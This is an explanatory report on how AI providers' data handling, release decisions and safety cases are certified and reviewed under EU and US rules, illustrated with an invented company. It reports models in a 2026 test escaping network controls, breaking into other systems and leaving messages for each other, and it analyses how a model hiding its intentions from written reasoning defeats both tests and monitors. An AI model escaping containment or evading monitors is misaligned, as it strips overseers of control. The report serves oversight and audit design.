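# Certifying AI providers' internal processes before release and reviewing them afterwards

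## What is checked, when, by whom and under which rules

An AI provider is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and makes it available to others. US state laws call this a "developer". Reviewers can judge a provider by testing what its models do or by examining how it operates: where it gets its training data, who can stop a release, what staff do when a model starts causing harm, and what they record. The provider's process documentation is the written account of these practices and the records that show whether staff followed them.

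Outsiders can examine an AI provider's internal processes before release or afterwards. Ex-ante certification is a formal finding, before release, that the processes meet a stated standard. Ex-post review is any later check of whether staff followed the processes and whether the processes worked, such as a scheduled audit, a regulator's request for documents, or an investigation after an accident. Food and chemical firms have been subject to versions of both for decades. Both are new in AI, and people often speak of "certification" when a law only requires a company to assess itself, file a form, or post a document on its website.

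### Products, processes and organisations

In European law, conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets stated requirements (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it means the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements.

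Suppose the worry is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Testers check the product by putting dangerous questions to the finished model and scoring the answers. An examiner checks the process by finding out whether the provider runs such tests on every version, who reads the results, and whether the last bad result led anyone to change anything. A check of the organisation is wider and covers its quality management system, which is the whole set of policies, procedures and responsibilities by which the company keeps its work to a standard. The boundaries between these checks are not sharp. One of the AI Act's procedures, for example, has an outside body examine the quality management system together with the technical documentation of a particular AI system.

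Product tests and process checks cannot replace each other. A product test gives direct evidence, but only about one version and the questions the testers thought of. Evidence about a process is still useful when the next version comes out, but it is indirect. Staff can follow a careful procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model if no step covers its particular fault.

### Names for the checks, and who does them

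An evaluation measures what a model or system does and produces a finding, such as a score. In an audit, an examiner compares evidence with set criteria and reports where the two diverge. Even a highly critical audit report can leave the provider free to carry on. In certification, an independent body states that the criteria are met and usually issues a certificate. Licensing makes that statement a condition of going to market. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a study of AI accountability by a US telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats licensing as mandatory certification before release.

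Licensing had serious support when NTIA collected comments. OpenAI backed licences for future generations of the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wanted certification before release to cover information security and safety culture as well as technical safety, so the company's conduct would have been assessed along with its model. Engine, which represents startups, objected that licences would give established companies a "regulatory moat". NTIA thought it impractical to certify every AI system and did not settle how to balance proof against easy market entry. Laws since then have mostly not followed the licensing proposals, and no regime described below requires a licence before a frontier model is released.

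Checks also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier, with an interest in the result and often some leverage. In a third-party check, the examiner is a body that neither made the product nor wants to buy it. Its independence is a matter of degree, because it often works under a contract with the company it assesses, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act on this point. The Act's notified bodies, independent organisations that member states have authorised to assess conformity, are third parties in this sense.

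"Internal control" has two meanings that are easily confused. To an auditor, an internal control is a specific step that prevents or detects a failure, such as a second signature before release. Under the AI Act's "conformity assessment procedure based on internal control", the provider assesses its own system and no outside body takes part.

### Why regulators turn to processes

Regulators can specify what a safe product looks like, but Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* when this approach fails. They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they target. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or steps a firm must use when it acts. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They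 require the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the controls and correct what goes wrong, but leave the content of the plan largely to the firm.

A government can set a performance standard if it can measure the harmful output cheaply, and it can prescribe the technology if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Both options work poorly when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Coglianese and Lazer find the strongest theoretical case for regulating management in these conditions, because it uses the firm's knowledge of its own hazards, which is greater than the regulator's. They call this benefit potential because a firm that does not share the public's goal may write a good plan and never carry out the expensive parts.

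Meat inspection in the US is one example. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is nearly useless for detecting bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to map each stage of production, find the points where they could remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what happened when a limit was breached. Plants do not need advance approval for the plan. Inspectors can read the plan and the records later, and can take their own samples.

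Other regulators have combined the parts differently. Under US workplace rules for hazardous chemicals, firms must certify their own operating procedures every year and provide for a compliance audit every three years. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a reduction plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The firm has no duty to carry out the plan, so a plan can be genuinely certified without affecting what anyone does.

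Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI, whose uses are too varied and change too fast for a regulator to write fixed rules for all of them. Even a simple prohibition can fail. If developers are forbidden to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) extends the point to general-purpose models, where the difficulty of monitoring and enforcement also weakens performance standards and liability after the fact. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that the argument has limits. An AI-assisted brake can be tested in the same way as any other brake, and a law could require a chatbot to respond to a request about self-harm with the number of a crisis line. Where a regulator can specify the safe output, it probably should. For other uses, Coglianese and Crum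 favour required management systems, an approach that has had some measured successes in food safety and pollution control.

The argument assumes that the firm understands its own product. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt this for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and carry them out. They studied four regulatory systems, including UK financial services and the AI Act, and found that all four rely on much the same internal governance cycle, in which the firm identifies risks, puts safeguards in place, monitors for failure and makes improvements. If nobody can foresee what an agent will do, the first step gives the firm little basis for the later ones. Knowledge of the risks is also split among the company that trained the model, those that adapted it and the one that uses it.

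The case for management-based rules is weaker when a provider cannot fully predict its agent, but it still holds because the provider knows far more about the agent than a regulator that has never run it. Oversight therefore has to rely more on monitoring while the system runs, and less on a plan approved before launch or a review a year later.

### The main regimes

| Regime | Who it covers | From when | Approval before release? | Certificate? |
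|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (Annex III) | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 | Usually self-assessment; an outside body for some biometric systems | Only where a notified body does the assessment |
| EU AI Act, regulated products (Annex I) | Providers of AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, where product law already demands an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | Yes, by the procedure in the product's own law | Generally yes |
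| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider offering such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No | No |
| California frontier law | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties start above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | No | No |
| New York frontier law | Same two thresholds | 1 January 2027 | No | No |
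| Illinois frontier law | Same two thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 | No | No, but an audit report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that volunteers | Published December 2023 | No | Yes, for the management system |

Only two kinds of arrangement in the table produce a certificate: an assessment by an outside body under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, and voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any model. The other regimes rely on self-assessment, publication, filing and the threat of enforcement. For most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and law enforcement, the provider assesses itself. A provider of biometric systems may do the same if it fully applies harmonised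 standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the Act. Otherwise it needs an assessment by an outside body, called a notified body.

The high-risk rules for Annex III should have applied from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The rules will therefore apply on the new dates even if the standards are not ready. A system already on the market stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August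 2030 in any case. The delay does not cover transparency duties elsewhere in the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, with stricter duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10^25 operations. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate these models even before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission decides whether to use these powers, and a provider it does not contact may release its model.

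The three American laws share a design. A model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Illinois defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Levi and colleagues list a 100-person threshold and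 a $100 million compute-cost condition for New York, but New York amended its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, so a developer near either threshold would need to check the amended text.

Federal law could still displace all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would displace them for three years. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September, and that the three states had already agreed to accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards for some of the duties they impose.

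Outside checks are also scarce beyond the US and the EU. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in verification, compliance and accountability.

### An invented provider

Larkmoor is an invented company that trains general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, earns well over $500 million a year, and sells in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, so every frontier rule in the table applies to it or soon will. It releases a new model version every six weeks, or eight to nine a year, and nobody has to approve them.

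That release schedule makes it awkward to check Larkmoor one product at a time. A three-month outside examination would finish just as the second successor to the examined version went on sale. An Illinois auditor reviewing 2028 will face eight or nine versions, several of them already withdrawn. But Larkmoor's process for deciding that a version is ready stays the same long enough to examine. That process consists of the tests Larkmoor runs, the person who signs and the records it keeps.

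Suppose Larkmoor also sells a tool, built on its own model, that ranks job applicants. From 2 December 2027 that tool is a high-risk system, which Larkmoor may assess itself. Because Larkmoor makes both the model and the tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises both and can inspect Larkmoor's premises. The exemption for systems already on the market is unlikely to cover the tool for long, because Larkmoor has a new model every six weeks and switching the tool to a new model could well count as a significant change in its design.

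## Documenting training data

Larkmoor's staff shape a new model well before training starts by choosing which data to use and which to discard. Nobody can recover those choices from the finished model, so a provider has to record them as it makes them, in enough detail for an outsider to check the record against the data.

A rough note explaining why staff picked a source, written the day they picked it, is more useful to a reviewer than a polished description written the week before release. Developers build datasets in an improvised, back-and-forth way, and Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that they then document the work as a clean sequence of steps, which hides the choices somebody might have contested.

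### From sources to deletion

For each source, the provider should note the owner, the version, the date, the reason for wanting it and the legal basis for using it, such as a licence, a user's consent or an exception in the law. EU copyright law, for example, allows text and data mining of works a developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. A reviewer can pick twenty sources, ask for the licences and check whether they permit training.

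If the provider collects web pages itself, it should record the name of its crawler (the program that fetches them), the dates, how the crawler chose pages, and how it treated paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not fetch. Orr notes that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI prioritize pages, and cites research in which such choices produced too much older, well-linked, English-language material from institutions. To check how the crawler treated a site's robots.txt, a reviewer can compare the crawl log with archived copies of the file from the same dates.

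Providers then filter the data to remove spam, duplicates, illegal material and anything else they do not want. A useful record gives each filter's version and settings, the number of items it removed from each source, and its error rate on a hand-checked sample. The reviewer can rerun the filter on a few thousand items and read what it kept and what it removed. The reviewer cannot do this if the provider says only that it "filters for quality and safety".

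Some training data needs labels from people, who may mark a comment as abusive or harmless, or rank several answers from a model. The provider should keep the instructions it gave these labellers, details of who they were and how it paid them, and a record of how often two labellers disagreed about the same item. A reviewer can give the same instructions to new people and compare their labels with the original ones. A large mismatch suggests that the instructions changed or that the original labellers were rushing.

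Synthetic data is material that an AI model generated. Its record needs to include the generating model, the prompts, the purpose and any checks that staff ran, because faults in the generating model can pass into the new one. If the provider has documented those faults, a reviewer knows what to look for.

Providers have little incentive to write a good list of known gaps in their training data, so an empty list should concern a reviewer. The list should cover the languages, regions, groups and periods that the data cover poorly, and what staff did about each gap. A reviewer can compare it with the places where the provider sells. If Larkmoor offers its hiring tool in Finland but trained it almost entirely on American CVs, the list should include that gap.

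The provider also has to keep test data apart from training data. The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines training data as data used to fit the model, validation data as data used to tune the learning process, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before release. If test questions leak into the training data, the model can score well from memory. The record should therefore show when staff set the test data aside, who has had access to it since, and how much overlap with the training data staff found. Searching the training data for the test questions catches exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations.

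When a person withdraws consent or a licence ends, the provider should log the request, every dataset version that held the item, the date of removal and any model already trained on it. The log should include these models because deleting a document from a dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it. A reviewer can check that items were removed by searching the current datasets for those named in a few old requests.

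### Tracing an output back to its data

Data lineage is the record that links each version of a dataset to the training runs that used it. When staff freeze a dataset, software computes a fingerprint from its contents, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The dataset's entry lists its sources and the versions of the filters applied to it. Each training run's entry lists the fingerprints of its datasets, and each release's entry names its training run. An engineer can follow these links backwards from a release to its sources, or forwards from a source to every model trained on it.

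Suppose a parent in Lisbon asks Larkmoor's model, in Portuguese, how much fever syrup to give a small child. The correct dose is 2.5 ml, but the model answers 25 ml. The usage log shows that release 31 produced the answer. The release record identifies the training run, and the run record lists 140 dataset versions. Engineers search these for the syrup's name near "25 ml" and find 600 pages, nearly all from one crawl of a Portuguese parents' forum. The original forum pages read "2,5 ml", but Larkmoor's script for extracting text had dropped the decimal commas.

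Larkmoor has a filter that removes pages whose doses disagree with a reference list, and it should have caught this. According to its log, it removed about four in every thousand pages from English health sites, but none of the 1.2 million pages from the forum. The filter recognised only English drug names. These figures were in the log before training began, and anyone who compared removal rates by source would probably have asked why no forum pages had been removed.

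Finding the pages does not prove that they caused the wrong answer. But release 28, the last one trained without the forum, gives the correct dose when engineers ask it the same question. That is fairly good evidence that the pages were the cause, although the two releases differ in other ways. To be surer, Larkmoor could train two small models, one with the pages and one without.

The engineers then follow the links forwards. The same dataset version also went into releases 29 and 30, and release 30 has generated synthetic health answers for release 32, which is still in training. Larkmoor therefore has to correct three released models, discard a batch of synthetic data, and repair a script and a filter. Without lineage, it could have patched only the one answer and trained the error into the next release.

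### What the rules ask for

In the EU, the more detailed documents generally have the smaller audience.

| Rule | What it asks about data | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Origin, collection, preparation, labelling, assumptions, checks for bias, and gaps, with datasheets describing the datasets | Authorities on request; a notified body where one does the assessment |
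| EU AI Act, model documentation (general-purpose models) | Type and origin of data, how staff obtained and selected it, cleaning and filtering, number of data points, checks for bias | The AI Office on request; customers who build on the model get a shorter version |
| EU AI Act, copyright policy (general-purpose models) | How the provider finds and respects owners' opt-outs | The AI Office; publication is voluntary |
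| EU AI Act, training-content summary (general-purpose models) | Main sources by category, with rough sizes | The public |
| California's AB 2013 (generative AI) | A high-level summary in twelve categories | The public |

Besides documentation, Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Larkmoor's hiring tool will have to meet that standard, but Larkmoor may do the assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the datasheets unless an authority asks for them.

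The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to completing a standard Model Documentation Form, updating it for new versions of the model and keeping earlier forms for ten years. A customer who needs more information to build on the model safely and legally should normally get it within 14 days. The AI Office can ask for any part of the documentation. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

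The public summary follows a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. How much a provider must disclose depends on the source:

- For pages it scraped, the provider names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of web domains by volume of content. Small firms list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- It names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
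- For data under a commercial licence, it confirms that it has such deals and gives the type of material, such as text or video.
- For user data, it discloses whether it trained on people's conversations with its models, and describes in general terms any other services it drew on.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated it if they are on the market, and describes them if they are not.

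Providers filling in the template do not have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report total size only in three broad bands. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Larkmoor would tick the same box for 11 trillion as for 60 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this as a retreat from the precise figures the organisation had proposed.

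Larkmoor can use one summary for several versions if the contents would be identical. Otherwise it can publish a short summary of the data it added and link to the original. If it keeps training a model already on the market, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not go through individual works to see whether the provider used them. A reviewer who checks only the summary could therefore easily miss an omission, and would need the lineage records to find it.

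AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its twelve disclosure categories include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted, private or synthetic material. Orr finds the first statements vague. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but a novelist cannot use it to find out whether OpenAI trained on a particular book. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective.

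### How much developers disclose

Data is still among the subjects AI companies disclose least about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest in a yearly series, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including 20 on data. The developers averaged 9.2 out of 34. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored 3 at most, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM, however, scored all 34, so full disclosure on these indicators is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

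The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that fall is probably because the test got harder, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and the EU could not yet enforce its rules then.

The number of public summaries has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. By early December there were at least 80 from all providers, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin. The group found no summary for another 46 models that it believes need one. Enforcement began in August, and that month the Commission contacted developers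 that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The legal duty and the threat of fines very likely account for much of the growth.

The quality of the summaries has not kept up. AIAL grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright owners. Every OpenAI summary it has graded got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's did no better. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which release open models, got mostly A grades. Summaries for IBM's recent Granite models are listed as missing, although IBM got a perfect score on data in the index a year earlier.

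The grades are one group's judgement, but they are based on specific omissions. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Some wrote that they "may" take a step to filter illegal content, without saying whether they had taken it.

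### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, since knowing how a company selects and mixes its data is valuable to competitors. xAI has argued in court that AB 2013 violates the US Constitution by forcing it to reveal such secrets and compelling its speech. Orr reports that a federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

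The usual reply is tiered access, in which people see as much as their task requires. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what auditors might see into four kinds of information: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (including interviews and incident records) and technical (including logs, code and model evaluations). Access to technical material gives better assurance but makes a leak more damaging. The options Gomez and colleagues list for managing this risk include clean rooms, where an auditor can examine material but not take it away, and time limits on access.

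The approach was described for internal auditors, but it would suit outsiders too. An outside auditor could sit in Larkmoor's clean room, choose five outputs, trace each back to its sources, and leave with findings but no copies. The check would work without revealing Larkmoor's data mix to the public, which seems a good answer to the worry about trade secrets.

Tiered access does much less to reduce the risk of lawsuits. A court can order a company to hand over confidential records, so a developer that fears a copyright claim has a reason not to keep them. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, and Orr thinks such litigation has encouraged secrecy about data. But according to the Commission's notice, one purpose of the public summary is to help copyright owners enforce their rights. If a summary leads to a claim against a developer that used works unlawfully,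 the rule has worked as intended. Legal risk is a stronger objection to documentation where courts have not settled what the law allows, because a developer that documents its work honestly then takes on a risk that a less careful rival avoids.

The Commission also recommends that providers tell a copyright owner, on request, whether they scraped a particular site and trained on its protected content. This would let owners find out about their own work without making the provider publish its full list of sources. Compliance is voluntary, and requiring it would probably help copyright owners more than a longer public summary would.

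## Documenting model handling, release decisions and responsibility

When training ends, Larkmoor has a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Staff can copy, alter and use the file long before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists. The lineage records show what went into the model, but from this point the provider also has to record what people do with the file until it is deleted.

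| Step | What to write down | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity | Fingerprint of the weights, with the instructions, filters and tools that accompany them | Compute the fingerprint of the weights on a live server and compare |
| Access to the weights | Each person and program with access, the reason, the approver and the end date | Take ten people who left last year and look for later log entries in their names |
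| Security before release | The attackers that the defences should stop, and the defences | Read the last break-in test and see whether staff fixed what it found |
| Evaluations | Version, settings, tools, number of attempts, all results, and tests that staff dropped | Rerun one test at the recorded settings |
| Staff use | Start date, systems the model could reach, alerts and what followed | Match the alert log against the evidence for release |
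| Release decision | A one-page release record | Interview the people it names |
| Later changes | The change, the reason, the approver and the tests that staff repeated | Compare today's filters with the last recorded ones |
| Retirement | Date, reason, notice to customers, remaining copies | Search storage for the fingerprint of a retired version |

### From the first copy to the last

A version number is a poor way to identify a model because the provider can change what the model does without changing the number. Suppose Larkmoor keeps the weights of release 31 but adds a web browser and loosens a filter. Customers still see "release 31", although it can now do things that nobody tested. The record therefore has to link the weights to the filters, the tools and the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*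 has a similar rule in its safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report that describes each version on the market or in use, explains how the versions differ in risks and safeguards, and includes the system prompt.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, and the provider cannot get the copy back. Under the Code, a signatory names the attackers its defences should stop, including its own insiders, and maintains those defences until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Models weaker than one that anyone can already download are exempt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and regular reviews of who has access.

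The access record should cover software as well as people, because a list of employees with passwords would not reveal a break-in by a model. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), they got out through an internal service for fetching software packages, where they also left files as messages for one another.

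Readers need to know a test's settings to interpret its score. Larkmoor's model might solve 12 of 100 hacking tasks with one try at each, and 41 with twenty tries and a code editor. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Signatories to the Code give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the office can judge the scoring itself. Comparing providers is still hard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that outsiders can see little of how providers escalate a worrying result.

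Providers also decide which tests to run and when to stop. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these decisions affect how safe a model is, yet providers need not disclose them as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Its criticism of the Code is slightly too harsh, since signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But the office has to know what to ask for, so a list of the tests that staff planned and then dropped, with reasons, would help it considerably.

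Ordinary use by staff can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no transparency report. However, large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

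If a deliberate change after release materially undermines a signatory's reasons for calling the risks acceptable, the Code requires the signatory to redo the assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches the market. Giving the model a new tool or more computing power for each answer can be enough to trigger this requirement. Larkmoor's engineers adjust prompts and filters every week, and few of those adjustments will qualify. Two lines on each one would let a reviewer see which adjustments the engineers judged to require a new assessment.

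A thief can use a retired model as easily as a current one, so the retirement entry should account for every copy, including backups and copies in researchers' own folders or on customers' servers. Larkmoor may have a good reason to keep the weights. Its engineers could test the fever-syrup answer on release 28 only because somebody had kept that release. If Larkmoor keeps the weights, the entry should give the reason, and the security measures should stay in place.

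### Reviews before staff use and before release

A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until someone with the power to refuse has approved it. If the gate is just before public release, the obvious place for it, hundreds of employees may already have used the model for weeks with access to the company's own systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

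The safeguards need to be reviewed again at each stage because OpenAI relies on different ones. In research, the model runs in a sealed environment without internet access, and the company depends on containment and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm on its own. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Containment then provides much less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before staff start using the model this way, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

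Evidence from one stage is not enough to decide the next, because a model that did no harm in a sealed environment may have had no opportunity to do any. Unlike the first review, the second can also draw on weeks of real work with the model by people who were not trying to test it.

OpenAI set this rule itself, and no outsider has to approve either step. The rule is also loosely worded, since the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, "may" examine the decision at each stage. A board committee oversees the process. A reviewer would want to know which decisions the group must examine.

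A release gate works better if the provider sets the threshold before it sees the score. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the stronger safeguards followed from a rule the company had already written.

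### Safety cases

Reviewers at a gate can review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. With only a folder of test results, reviewers would have to work out for themselves why the results are evidence of safety.

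Say Larkmoor wants its staff to use release 32 as a coding agent with internet access. The main claim is that the model will not send its own weights out of the company. Three smaller claims support it. The model will not try; if it tries, it will not get at the weights; and if it gets at them, a monitor will stop the transfer. Larkmoor estimates from its tests that these claims have a 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 3 in 100 chance of failing, respectively. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three claims fail is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 1 in 67,000.

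But suppose the behaviour tests and the monitor both work by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A model that keeps its intentions out of that reasoning would pass the tests and go undetected by the monitor. The third safeguard then adds nothing in the cases where the first has failed, and the figure becomes 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, which is more than thirty times worse on the same test results. Nobody would notice the shared assumption in a folder of results, but a critical reader can find it in a safety case, where it appears twice.

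In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The same caution applies to numbers like Larkmoor's, whose reliability depends on the quality of the tests used to produce them.

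A more basic objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the model is safe enough. One remedy, which the Code of Practice uses, is to make them state in advance what would prove them wrong. A signatory's Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim version and thinks the provider is acting in good faith. The office does not have to approve the report.

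### A one-page release record

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so a provider also needs a short record of what it decided. Larkmoor's record for the public launch of release 32 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 32, with the fingerprint of its weights; system prompt 14; filter set 9 |
| Claim | The public can use release 32 without a novice getting materially closer to making a biological weapon. The claim does not cover copies that customers retrain. |
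| Evidence | With filters off, the model solved 38 of 100 laboratory problems. Release 31 solved 29, and our limit is 50. With filters on, outside testers got 3 useful answers in 400 attempts. Three weeks of staff use produced no alert about biology. |
| Gaps | The outside testers had six days and worked only in English. |
| Dissent | The head of biology testing calls the rise from 29 to 38 the largest so far, thinks six days too short, and wants two more weeks of tests before any release. |
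| Decision | Sell to existing business customers from 4 May, because we have checked their identities. Open to the public on 18 May if further tests stay below 50. |
| Signatory | Head of research, 2 May |
| Who could have said no | Chief risk officer: agreed, on condition of the delay for the public. Head of security: agreed. Board risk committee: received the file on 30 April and did not object. |
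| Conditions | Lapses if anyone adds a tool, changes the filters or allows retraining. The duty director can withdraw the model in an emergency. |

Larkmoor could have written a single sentence instead: "The release committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that release 32 was ready." If a customer got dangerous instructions in June by asking in Portuguese, an investigator with the full record could see that Larkmoor knew the outside tests were only in English. She could ask the chief risk officer why the condition covered time but not languages. With only the single sentence, every member could truthfully tell her that the committee decided, and she would have to find out who was on it, which members knew about the gap, and whether any of them could have stopped the release alone.

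Recording names is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. After a year, Larkmoor has eight or nine of these records, and a reviewer can count how often each person refused a release, delayed it or attached a condition. If the chief risk officer agreed to every release without conditions, the models may all have been safe, or the officer may have been unable to refuse in practice. The reviewer then has a reason to ask which is true.

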